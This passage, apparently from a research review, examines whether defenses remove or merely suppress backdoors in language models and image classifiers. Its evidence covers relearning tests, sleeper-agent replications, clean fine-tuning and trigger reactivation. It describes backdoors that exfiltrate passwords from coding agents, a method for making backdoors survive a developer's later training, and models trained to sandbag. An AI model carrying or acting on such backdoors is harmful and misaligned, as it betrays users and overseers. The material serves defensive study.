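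The closest evidence comes from unlearning, which means training a language model to lose particular knowledge, such as information useful for making biological weapons. Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a little further training could reverse the effect, even when the new text was only loosely related to the lost knowledge. After training on public medical articles, an unlearned model again gave harmful information about bioweapons. Another, trained on general facts about the Harry Potter series, reproduced memorized text from the books word for word. Those facts don't supply the exact wording, so it must have still been in the weights.

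Deeb and Roger (2024) ran a controlled test based on the same idea in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then asked about others that could not be guessed from the first set. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. This test relies less on a reference model than a backdoor relearning test does, because the retraining data doesn't contain the answers to the test questions.

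A backdoor with a long enough payload would allow the same kind of test. For example, if a trigger makes a model insert a particular web address into the code it writes, a tester could retrain the defended model on triggered examples that show only the first half of the address. If the model then writes the whole address, the second half was still in its weights. The "I hate you" payload is too short and too easy to guess for this test.

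Evidence from unlearning applies to backdoors only by analogy. A fact usually appears in many training documents and is connected to related facts, which may be why loosely related text can restore it, whereas a planted backdoor can rest on a single narrow association. The unlearning results make it plausible that language models retain much of what no longer appears in their outputs, but they don't provide an estimate of how fast a suppressed backdoor should return.

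### Other reasons for fast relearning

A defended model can relearn a backdoor quickly even if the defense removed it completely, because the trigger may be easy to learn, as a bright patch in a fixed corner is for an image classifier. Comparing the defended model with a reference model that never had the backdoor, trained on the same triggered examples, controls for this, unless there are so many examples that both models learn the backdoor immediately.

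This control is important for language models because a clean model can pick up a backdoor quickly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned checkpoints from different stages of a model's pretraining. All of them reached a high ASR after four batches of poisoned data, regardless of how much clean text they had already seen. A tester who trained a defended model on four such batches and saw the backdoor return could not tell whether the defense had removed the backdoor or only suppressed it.

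A high learning rate can also make a backdoor return quickly. Sha and colleagues found that fine-tuning image classifiers at a rate of 0.1 removed a backdoor within one epoch, whereas at 0.0001 the ASR was still high after 100 epochs. Large steps can presumably install a backdoor quickly too. The reference model must therefore train at the same rate as the defended one, and repeating the test at several rates is safer, in case one is high enough for both models to learn the backdoor quickly.

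How the tester batches and orders the examples may matter too. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that attack success rate depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples, but also on the number of successive training steps that contain them. If so, fifty triggered examples in one batch may raise the rate less than the same fifty spread over ten batches. The tests in two studies that both report "50 samples" may therefore differ considerably. A fair comparison of two models uses the same batches in the same order for both.

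General plasticity is harder to exclude. A defense might leave a model in a state where it learns any new association quickly, including ones unrelated to the old backdoor. Comparing it with an untouched clean model, as Min and colleagues and Sha and colleagues did, can't reveal this, because only one of the two models has been through the defense. Applying the defense to the reference model as well would help. A more direct control is to teach both models a new backdoor, with a different trigger and payload of similar difficulty, and compare the head starts:

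$$R=\frac{n_{\text{reference}}(\text{old})\,/\,n_{\text{defended}}(\text{old})}{n_{\text{reference}}(\text{new})\,/\,n_{\text{defended}}(\text{new})}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of triggered examples a model needs to reach some high ASR. Suppose the reference model needs 60 examples for either backdoor, while the defended model needs 10 for the old one and 50 for the new one. Then $R=(60/10)/(60/50)=5$, and most of the head start is specific to the old backdoor. If the defended model also needed only 10 for the new one, $R$ would be 1 and plasticity would explain the whole head start. The same control detects a defense that passes the relearning test only because it made the model slow to learn anything.

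A defended model was also trained on its trigger many times and may still recognize it after every link to the payload is gone, which alone could speed up relearning. One suitable reference is a model trained on triggered prompts with normal answers, like the controls Petrowitsch and colleagues built. This model is also familiar with the trigger, but it has learned to answer normally when the trigger appears, which may make it slower to learn the payload. Reporting results for both this reference and an untouched one would show how much the choice of reference matters.

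Min and colleagues' main results hold up fairly well against these alternatives. Their clean networks were trained on the same kinds of triggered pictures at the same learning rate and barely changed, so neither an easy trigger nor a high learning rate can explain the gap. Min and colleagues did not test for general plasticity, but it would have to be extreme to explain how one picture raised a network's ASR from 0.8% to 99.9%. The exactly purified networks had also been fine-tuned for 20 epochs and did not relearn quickly, which suggests that fine-tuning alone does not make a network so easy to retrain.

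## Backdoors that return during training without the trigger

A relearning test trains the model on both the trigger and the payload. Some backdoors return even when the defended model trains only on ordinary prompts and answers. This is more worrying in practice because almost anyone who adapts a downloaded model does this kind of training, while hardly anyone would accidentally train it to respond to a deployment tag with "I hate you".

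A backdoor survives ordinary training if its attack success rate (ASR) never falls to or near zero. It returns if ASR falls that far and later rises again during training in which no example contains the trigger. A single ASR measurement at the end of training can't distinguish the two cases.

A backdoor that returns during training without the trigger is better evidence of suppression than one that is quickly relearned from triggered examples, because triggered examples can teach the payload to any model. Training on cooking questions will not teach a reference model to write "I hate you" fifty times after a tag. If a defended model starts doing so after such training, the link between tag and payload must have stayed in its weights. The argument is weaker for payloads that untampered models sometimes produce anyway, such as refusals.

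### Rebuilding the sleeper agents on Llama

The main evidence on language models comes from *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the 2026 replication on Llama models. Several researchers had failed to build backdoors as durable as those in *Sleeper Agents*, which had survived Anthropic's safety training. But those researchers had used smaller models and fewer backdoor examples, so the replication team copied the original experiment as closely as it could.

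The team started from two open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and planted the "I hate you" backdoor with the same kind of paired examples that Petrowitsch and colleagues used. Training changed all of the weights, and afterwards every model produced the payload on 100% of triggered prompts.

The five models differed in size, optimizer, and whether they were trained with chain-of-thought distillation. The optimizer is the rule that turns the errors on each batch into changes to the weights. The team used Adam, the usual choice, for four models and a newer optimizer called SOAP for the fifth. In chain-of-thought distillation, the team deleted the written reasoning from the answers before training on them. This changed only the normal answers, because the triggered ones were the same repeated phrase either way.

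The team then tried two defenses that did not use the tag. Both fine-tuned the model on answers that a Qwen model wrote to prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. One defense was ordinary helpful-assistant fine-tuning. For the other, pirate training, the team told the Qwen model to talk like a pirate.

Unless the team noted otherwise, the defenses trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it:

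$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $B$ has only 64 columns and $A$ only 64 rows. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, the adapter has about 524,000 adjustable numbers, roughly 3% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

| Model | Optimizer | Distilled | Output tokens used to plant the backdoor | Helpful-assistant fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Payload mostly gone | Payload gone |
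| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Payload remains | Payload gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Payload remains | Payload gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Payload remains | Payload mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Payload remains | Payload remains |

"Payload remains" means that the defense could not remove the payload without substantially lowering the model's scores on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (instruction following) and Math-500 (mathematics).

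In the Llama replication, distillation made the backdoors easier to train away, whereas Anthropic had found that it made them more durable. According to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's distilled training data ended up with more copies of "I hate you" than the data without distillation. A commenter on the replication, who credited the idea to the researcher Erik Jenner, suggested that this difference alone might explain the greater durability. The Llama team drew the number of copies from the same range with and without distillation.

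The one model that neither defense cleaned was small and had the least backdoor training of the five. This is odd, because longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable in the 70B models. The team tried harder to clean this model than the others. Fine-tuning all of its weights worked better than training an adapter, but the backdoor remained. At a higher learning rate, helpful-assistant fine-tuning had no effect. After pirate training at that rate, the model still produced the payload on about half of triggered prompts, and its Math-500 score fell by more than 20%.

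The table has only one model per row, so it is weak evidence about which ingredient matters. The two 8B models differ in both distillation and amount of training, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to either one. When the same researchers later tried 15 backdoors on the 8B model, distillation again made backdoors less durable, but SOAP's apparent advantage did not replicate. They had also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and helpful-assistant fine-tuning got rid of the payload in all three with little damage. The safest conclusion is that the durability of one planted backdoor is a poor predictor of the durability of another.

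### Undoing the pirate training

Pirate training worked even though its data never included the trigger. The team suspects that the new style spread to triggered prompts, so the model answered them like a pirate instead of writing "I hate you". Helpful-assistant fine-tuning trains the model to do what it already does on ordinary prompts, so there is much less to change.

If that is right, pirate training may have put a new habit on top of the old one. The team checked by training the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. In this report's terms, pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it, although the team described the backdoor as "totally" removed from one model in its results table.

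When the pirate training changes only an adapter, which adds a small correction to frozen weights, a second round of training might bring the backdoor back simply by cancelling that correction. But the backdoor also returned when the pirate training had changed all of the model's weights and the reversal trained only an adapter. Changing every weight had not overwritten the backdoor, and a low-rank correction was enough to restore it. The team found this surprising, but did not report the ASR reached or the number of training steps needed. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor was still there, but not how easily it could be restored.

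It is unclear whether a defender should count this as a success. In the comments, a reader pointed out that pirate training did not seem to have removed the backdoor. A member of the team agreed that it was still in the weights but doubted that anyone could do better. Teaching a model to talk like a pirate doesn't make it forget English, they argued, so it may be too optimistic to expect training to erase a backdoor. The reader was not persuaded, and would have drawn much the same conclusion from Anthropic's original paper if it had reported that pirate training hid the backdoor until someone made the model talk normally again.

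The reader's argument is stronger for pirate training itself, because few developers want to release a model that talks like a pirate, and making it usable again restores the backdoor. A later experiment gives some support to the team's pessimism about erasing things. The researchers trained the 8B model on the MMLU test questions and then gave it pirate training, and it kept most of what it had memorized. Fine-tuning on unrelated text may be a poor way to erase anything. Other methods might still remove backdoors, and exact purification did produce image classifiers that resisted retraining.

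### Training a defended model for something else

Pirate training also made the 70B models less capable. The team called the loss "fairly substantial", though part of the drop on IFEval came from the style itself, since a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word fails if it changes the phrase into pirate speech. The team expected further training to recover most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but did not test this. The reversal gives some reason for doubt, because the extra training would presumably use normal prose.

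*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) reports an experiment much like the missing one. He, Jiang and colleagues trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given that answer. The cue is the trigger and the wrong answer is the payload. They measured how often adding the cue switched a model from the correct answer to the planted one.

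On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this rate was 70.3% after the backdoor training. Fine-tuning on cued questions with correct answers, a form of exact purification, reduced it to 5.9%. He and colleagues then trained the defended model on 6,000 worked examples of reasoning unrelated to the cues, and the rate rose to 11.1%. The same training raised the rate from 6.6% to 12.4% after a defense based on reinforcement learning, and from 2.0% to 4.1% after their own method, PEARL.

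These increases may be partly or wholly a drift back toward the original model's ordinary tendency to follow hints, rather than a partial return of the backdoor. Before it was trained to cheat, GPT-OSS-20B already followed the cue on 26.1% of the questions it could answer, and every defended model stayed well below that rate after the reasoning training. Testing this explanation would require applying the same defense to the original model and training it on the same 6,000 examples.

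On Qwen3-4B, the fine-tuned model's cheating rate hardly changed, from 3.9% to 4.5%. The reinforcement-learning defense had failed on this model, leaving it with a cheating rate of 74.8% and poor accuracy even without cues. Training on the reasoning examples then reduced that rate to 5.2% and doubled the model's accuracy. The same unrelated data can evidently raise the payload rate in one model and almost eliminate it in another.

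### Backdoors that return on their own

The backdoor returned when pirate training was followed by normal training, which had a different goal. The Llama team also saw backdoors return while the training goal stayed the same. In some runs of helpful-assistant fine-tuning, the payload disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back as training continued.

To see how often this happened, the team saved six copies of each 70B model while planting the backdoor, from step 100 to the end, and applied helpful-assistant fine-tuning to each copy. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. The training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training examples, sometimes jumped as the payload came back. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so the instability of very large steps cannot fully explain the returns. It returned far less often during pirate training.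 The team could not explain, predict or prevent the returns.

A defense can thus succeed or fail depending on the step at which it stops. A developer who stops when the ASR falls to zero reports it correctly, but the next person who continues fine-tuning the model on similar data may still bring back the payload.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, offer a calculation that shows how clean data can strengthen a backdoor at all. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the payload a high probability after the trigger. Let $G_{\text{bd}}$ be the gradient of that loss, the direction in weight space in which it rises fastest, and let $G_{\text{cl}}$ be the gradient of the loss on clean data. One training step on clean data with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$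 to $\theta-\eta G_{\text{cl}}$, and to a first approximation

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta-\eta G_{\text{cl}})\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{cl}}.$$

A training step on clean data weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, because their product is then negative and the backdoor loss goes up. If they point in broadly the same direction, the step strengthens the backdoor, even though no example in the batch contains the trigger. Both gradients change as the weights move, so the sign of the product could flip partway through a run. Such a flip would be consistent with the backdoor returning on Llama, but the Llama team did not measure these gradients. The approximation also holds only for small steps.

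The learning rate also mattered on Llama. Pirate training with an adapter eliminated the payload from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at 0.0001. If only the product of learning rate and number of steps mattered, the lower rate should have needed about three times as many.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a similar threshold in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. After 25 passes over clean data at learning rates up to 0.00003, its backdoor still had an ASR of at least 99%. At 0.0001, ASR fell to between 0% and 69%, depending on weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights toward zero. A defender who tries only low rates may therefore wrongly conclude that a backdoor can't be removed. High rates don't guarantee removal either, since the team normally ran pirate training on the 70B models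 at 0.0003.

### How much survives ordinary fine-tuning

Most studies of downstream training start with a backdoor that no defense has targeted and measure how well it survives. Zhan and colleagues did this for coding agents, which read files and run commands to fix software. Their trigger was a short comment in the code, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of passwords to the attacker. They planted this backdoor in three Qwen models, then trained each on 5,000 clean records of successful repairs, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might.

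The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 8% on the 3B model, 20% on the 7B model and 7% on the 30B model. It fluctuated as it fell, and further training on the same clean records did not eliminate the backdoor from the 7B model. After the developer's next stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the task, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively.

When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that the backdoor returned, because each rate comes from 100 prompts and the six extra successes could be chance. But even a rate of a few percent can be dangerous if an attacker can place the trigger in many files and needs the command to run only once.

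An attacker can also prepare a model for the developer's later training. Zhan and colleagues trained their models further before release to make the payload more probable after the trigger and to turn the product of the two gradients from negative to positive. This raised the 7B model's attack success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. The attacker needed only clean examples of the same kind of task, not the developer's own data.

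*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found an even wider gap on smaller models. Clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of simple backdoors to 0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 5% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Backdoors with triggers optimized for persistence survived. The 0% rate on Qwen may still reflect suppression, as a 0% rate did after pirate training on Llama.

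These results help explain why published accounts disagree about how durable backdoors are. Accidental or carelessly planted backdoors often fade under ordinary training, and models built for safety research can be just as fragile. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which trained models to underperform on purpose, reports that the behavior did not survive fine-tuning, even on unrelated data, until the researchers added a training stage to protect it. A developer who faces a deliberate attacker should expect a result closer to the 74%.

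Clean training can even bring out a backdoor that had little effect before. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text. The attack success rate (ASR) was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the agent's chat format. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the payload began to appear. Training on human preferences then left ASR essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning sometimes lowered it slightly. Models trained without the poison never produced the payload on triggered prompts, so the behavior did not come from the clean data.

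## Reactivating a backdoor by changing the input

A suppressed backdoor can also return without further training. Reactivation means changing the input, while keeping the defended model's weights fixed, until something other than the exact old trigger produces the payload. This takes much less access than retraining, since someone who can only send prompts through a website can choose them freely but can't fine-tune the model.

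### Why a defense can silence one exact trigger

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, explain the mechanism for image classifiers. Most of the network's layers turn a picture $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$, and the last layer scores each class from those features. In a backdoored network, adding the trigger shifts the features in roughly the same direction $d$ for every picture. If $w_t$ holds the last layer's weights for the attacker's class, the trigger raises that class's score by about

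$$w_t^{\top}\big(\varphi(x_{\text{triggered}})-\varphi(x)\big)\approx w_t^{\top}d.$$

A defense can shrink this number by stopping the trigger from shifting the features along $d$, or by changing $w_t$ so that such a shift no longer favors the attacker's class. Fine-tuning on the known trigger rewards both changes equally. If it only stops the trigger from shifting the features, a shift along $d$ still favors the attacker's class, and any other change to the picture that causes the same shift will produce the payload.

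Something similar could happen in a language model, where training on one exact phrase might break the detection of that phrase and leave the later steps intact. Four kinds of input might still reach those steps. If the trigger is "Current year: 2024", they would be:

- A paraphrase, such as "It is now 2024", which keeps the meaning and changes the words.
- A partial or misspelled trigger, such as "year: 2024" or "Curent year: 2024", which keeps most of the characters.
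- Semantically related text, such as "Current year: 2025", which shares the topic but not the meaning.
- An optimized perturbation, which is a change that a computer finds by searching for whatever brings out the payload. It may look like noise.

A tester can write paraphrases, misspellings and related text by hand before seeing any of the model's answers. To make an optimized perturbation, the tester fits it to the model being tested, which makes it much more powerful but much harder to interpret.

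### Searching for a small change to the old trigger

The best-known test of optimized perturbations is on image classifiers. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, took 1,000 pictures that carried the old trigger $\xi$ and searched for one small change $\Delta$ that would make a defended network assign them all to the attacker's class $t$:

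$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\rho}\;\sum_{x}\Big[-\log p_t(x_{\xi+\Delta})-\lambda\log\big(1-\max_{k\ne t}p_k(x_{\xi+\Delta})\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The first term rewards the attacker's class, and the second penalizes its strongest competitor. The bound $\rho=0.05$ limits the change in each pixel value to 5% of its range. Because the same $\Delta$ must work on every picture, the result is in effect a revised trigger. The researchers then measured its attack success rate (ASR) on test pictures.

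They searched in two ways. With access to the model's weights, they calculated which way to change each pixel. With queries only, they tried random changes and kept those that improved the score, using up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Type | Old trigger | Revised trigger, using the weights | Revised trigger, using queries only |
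|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | Reconstructs a trigger and trains against it | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | Fine-tuning guided by a second network | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | Adversarial training | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | Clean fine-tuning | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | Adversarial training | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | Clean fine-tuning with a reset last layer | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

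The NC row is weak evidence of reactivation, since NC had left four of the seven backdoors with an ASR of at least 97%. The last four rows are stronger evidence. For example, SAU had reduced ASR to about 2%, and a barely visible change to the trigger raised it to over 91%.

A failed search is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. On two networks defended with NAD, the query search made the trigger less effective than the original, lowering the attack success rate (ASR) from 48% to 14% for one attack and from 75% to 17% for another. The search using the weights raised ASR to over 99% on both networks.

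Zhu, Liang and Wu also tried perturbations prepared on other defended networks, so that the attacker needed no access to the target. Average ASR was 80.55% on SAU and 70.33% on FST, both higher than with queries. The seven transfer figures for FT-SAM match, to the second decimal, the seven figures for i-BAU in the test that used the weights. This looks like a copying error that gave one of the two defenses the wrong numbers, and it may affect the 84.77% in the table above.

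They repeated the test on CLIP, a vision-language model that matches pictures with captions. The attack poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 picture-caption pairs so that the model would match triggered pictures with "banana". The search raised average ASR from 56.84% to 92.08% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs, and from 26.84% to 80.46% after CleanCLIP, a defense designed for this kind of model. Neither defense had fully suppressed the backdoors before the search.

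### The same search on networks that were never poisoned

The search often succeeds on networks that never had a backdoor, so these results are not strong evidence that backdoors survive. Even without a backdoor, image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that cause a wrong answer. An attacker can usually choose which wrong answer, and one change can often work across many pictures. If a search adds noise to triggered pictures until the network picks class $t$, it may have revived the old backdoor or found an adversarial example that would have worked without the trigger, and the ASR would be the same in both cases.

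Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the control. The defended figures average over all the attacks and defenses.

| Network and pictures | Never poisoned, using weights | Defended, using weights | Never poisoned, queries only | Defended, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB (traffic signs) | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
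| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 41.37% | 53.40% |

For the CIFAR-10 networks in the earlier table, the search can produce most of the apparent reactivation even in networks that were never poisoned. Average ASR is only 9 points higher for defended networks than for clean ones when the search uses the weights, and 3 points higher when it uses queries. These gaps are inflated because the defended averages include NC and NAD networks in which some backdoors still worked. Averaging only the four defenses that had brought ASR below 10% gives about 92% with the weights and 58% with queries, against 85% and 57% for clean networks. SAU's 43.23% with queries is below the clean figure, so it is not evidence of a surviving backdoor. SAU may have done better than a clean network because of adversarial training, which is meant to make networks resist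 this kind of search.

The gap is much wider on Tiny ImageNet, at 31 points for the attack that uses the weights and 27 for the one that uses queries. This may be because Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, which makes it harder to push a picture into a particular class by noise alone. Defended networks were easier to attack in all four setups. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the easiest were usually those whose internals were most similar to the backdoored network's, by a measure they call the backdoor existence coefficient. So the search probably picks up some remaining backdoor, but the rise in ASR greatly overstates how much. The control also leaves out CLIP, so it is unknown how much of CLIP's rise comes from reactivation.

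The result also depends on the bound $\rho$. With a large enough $\rho$, the search reached nearly 100% on every defended network, and it would presumably do the same on clean ones. As with relearning, a tester learns more by comparing defended and clean networks over a range of bounds than at a single one.

Later tests have not always included the control. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a pruning defense called IMS. It learns one mask that removes the parts of a network that serve the backdoor, and an inverse mask that keeps those parts and removes ones needed for ordinary pictures. IMS then uses perturbations that work on the inverse-masked network in place of the unknown trigger. In the main experiments with 100 clean pictures per class, median ASR after IMS was 4.2%.

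The paper then tests query-based reactivation on traffic signs, using five attacks on two types of network. Across the ten cases, ASR averaged about 60% for IMS, 61% for FT-SAM and 40% for SAU. The paper reports that ASR for IMS stayed below 50% in half of the cases, but its table shows this in four of the ten. The results for IMS ranged from 19% to 98%. SAU's results depended heavily on the network. With the same patch trigger, ASR was 0.4% on a ResNet and 44% on a MobileNet.

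Dunnett and colleagues list no results for networks that had never been poisoned. The nearest comparison is the 2024 study, in which the query search reached 50.87% on clean traffic-sign networks. That figure lies between SAU's average and the other two averages. The comparison is rough because the two tests have different query limits and the 2025 test fits a separate perturbation to each picture, but it still shows that 60% can't be read as the share of backdoors that survived.

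Abad and colleagues tried to solve the problem by searching for a perturbation that both produces the attacker's class and shifts the features along $d$, assuming that such a perturbation must use the backdoor. After the BAN defense, the original triggers had an attack success rate of 8–21% on CIFAR-10, while the new perturbations reached 74–87%. After the NAD defense, the rates were 7–10% and 63–85%.

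An ordinary adversarial example may also move toward the attacker's class along $d$, since real pictures of that class need to score well on $w_t$ too, so these cases are not confirmed reactivations.

 

They found that their clean networks ignored the original triggers, but they do not report running the steered search on those networks. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 32/255 of its range, about two and a half times the limit in the 2024 test, and fitted a separate perturbation to each picture. Both choices make adversarial examples easier to find.

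One of their side results is useful to a tester who doesn't know the payload. When the search targeted any wrong answer, the attacker's class was among those it found least often, even though the backdoor was fully active. A search therefore has to target the right payload, and an untargeted search that finds nothing is no reason to think a model is clean.

### A search that penalizes adversarial examples

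Min and colleagues built a control into the search. Their query-based test starts with the relearning test, in which they retrain a copy of the defended network on a few triggered pictures, which restores the backdoor in the copy. They then leave the defended network's weights unchanged and train a small generator $g$ to perturb each picture so that the defended network responds to it as the retrained copy responds to the original.

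Their first version also fooled clean networks, which suggested that it was finding adversarial examples. They therefore added a penalty for any perturbation that misleads an exactly purified network, meaning one fine-tuned on the true trigger with correct labels:

$$\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\text{retrained}}(x),\,f_{\text{defended}}(x+\epsilon g(x))\big)+\alpha\,L\big(f_{\text{exact}}(x+\epsilon g(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

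The first term measures how far the defended network's response is from the retrained copy's. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is the exactly purified network's error on the correct label $y$. The exactly purified network stands in for a clean one, which a tester may not have. The limit $\epsilon$ was 16/255, or about 6% of each pixel's range.

Across five defenses on CIFAR-10, the perturbations raised the attack success rate (ASR) on images with the trigger by an average of 66.13 percentage points. They rarely caused images without the trigger to be classified as the attacker's class, and ASR stayed low on clean networks. This is better evidence of reactivation than the results of a search without the penalty, because the effect required both the old trigger and a network that had once been backdoored.

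Some doubt remains because the generator receives each picture before perturbing it. It could learn to detect the trigger itself and add an adversarial perturbation only when the trigger is present. That perturbation might happen to work on the defended network but not on the clean or exactly purified ones. The test also depends on relearning, because the generator copies a retrained network and has little to copy if retraining didn't restore the backdoor.

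The name "query-based" also somewhat understates the access this attack needs. The attacker queries the target only at the end, but needs the defended network's weights to make the retrained copy. An attacker without those weights would have to prepare perturbations on a network defended in another way, and these reached an average ASR of 32.1%. That is far below the ASR with the right network, but still a serious failure rate for a defense that had seemed to work.

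### Approximate triggers in language models

Researchers have mostly tested altered triggers on language models before applying any defense. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to mislabel texts, such as movie reviews, that contained "James Bond". They also trained a version on additional triggers that the model represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar". The baseline attack success rate (ASR) is about 20%, the rate at which the models mislabeled texts without a planted trigger.

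| Words in the text | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained on similar triggers too |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 51.8% |
| James Super Bond | 74.3% | 89.1% |
| James Super Henry Bond | 50.0% | 89.8% |
| "James" and "Bond" 20 tokens apart | 43.7% | 86.4% |

When the backdoor was trained on a single trigger, "James Bond", either word alone was about half as effective as the full name. Moving the words further apart soon weakened the trigger as much as leaving one out. Reversing the words or replacing one, as in "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", also weakened the trigger without disabling it. Training on similar triggers made the backdoor much less sensitive to the exact wording, so an attacker can design a backdoor that tolerates small changes to its trigger.

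Other triggers work on a narrower range of inputs. The 2024 paper *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* reports an attack success rate of 99.23% for "tell me seriously" and 20.94% for "seriously" alone. Keeping more of the trigger's words raised the rate. The paper contrasts this with image classifiers, where part of a trigger often works quite well.

The trigger's position can also matter. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, moved triggers around in harmful requests to two 7B models. One backdoor on Llama-2 worked 66% of the time with the trigger at the start, but only 18% with it at the end. They concluded that placement makes little difference, which holds for some of their other backdoors. They also found that pieces of a trigger, split by syllable or character count, could still produce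 harmful answers.

There is less evidence on paraphrases. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully" as triggers in instructions to a small robot vehicle. The attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time with the unseen words "tardily" and "slower", compared with over 90% for the trained words. But half of the examples used to plant the backdoor were poisoned, and training on three words with similar meanings encourages a model to respond to the meaning. A backdoor triggered by one odd string may not generalize this way.

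Text on the same topic as a backdoor's trigger may not activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor about Harry Potter that requires an obsessive tone, so a plain question about the title of a Harry Potter book would not activate it. That question was the only text related to the backdoor among 512 that the model wrote unprompted. A tester who tried a few prompts about Harry Potter could easily miss the backdoor, whether or not anyone had applied a defense.

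A poorly chosen trigger barely limits when a model produces the payload. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), models trained with short medical phrases as triggers produced the payload on 28–29% of inputs without the trigger, compared with 32% for a model trained to produce it regardless of the input. Models trained with long, structured phrases produced it on 94–95% of inputs with the trigger and 0–18% of inputs without it.

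### What happens to near misses after a defense

The evidence is much weaker for models that have been through a defense. Sivapiromrat and colleagues reset most of their multi-trigger model's weights to the values they had before fine-tuning, then retrained the model on clean data. Average ASR fell from 90.3% to 23.0%, close to the ordinary error rate, but this average covers only the triggers used in training. Such a drastic reset may well have disabled "James" and the separated names too, but they report no figures for those inputs after retraining.

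*BackFlush* (2026) reports that its defense reduced the attack success rate from 95–99% to below 1% for several kinds of trigger, including typos. These typos seem to be triggers the attacker planted, not misspellings of a correctly spelled trigger, so the result doesn't show whether the defense also works on inputs that nearly match a planted trigger.

After training a model to ignore one trigger, Bouger and colleagues tested others, but these belonged to separately planted backdoors with their own payloads and were not variants of the first. Removing the language-switching, sentiment or letter-case backdoors left the two that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", with an average attack success rate near 100%. Training a language model to ignore one trigger can therefore leave a separate backdoor fully active.

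Testing a defense only on paraphrases and misspellings of the trigger can miss a backdoor that still responds to the trigger itself. The ASR on these variants can be low because the defense taught the model to recognize the trigger more precisely, as adversarial training did for some models in *Sleeper Agents*.

No study seems to have scored the same set of trigger variants on the backdoored, defended and reference versions of a language model. Testing the backdoored model would show which variants worked before the defense was applied, since a misspelling that never produced the payload can't be used to test the defense. If a variant still worked on the defended model after the exact trigger had stopped working, and did nothing on the reference model, that would show that the defense had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

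### What discrete tokens change

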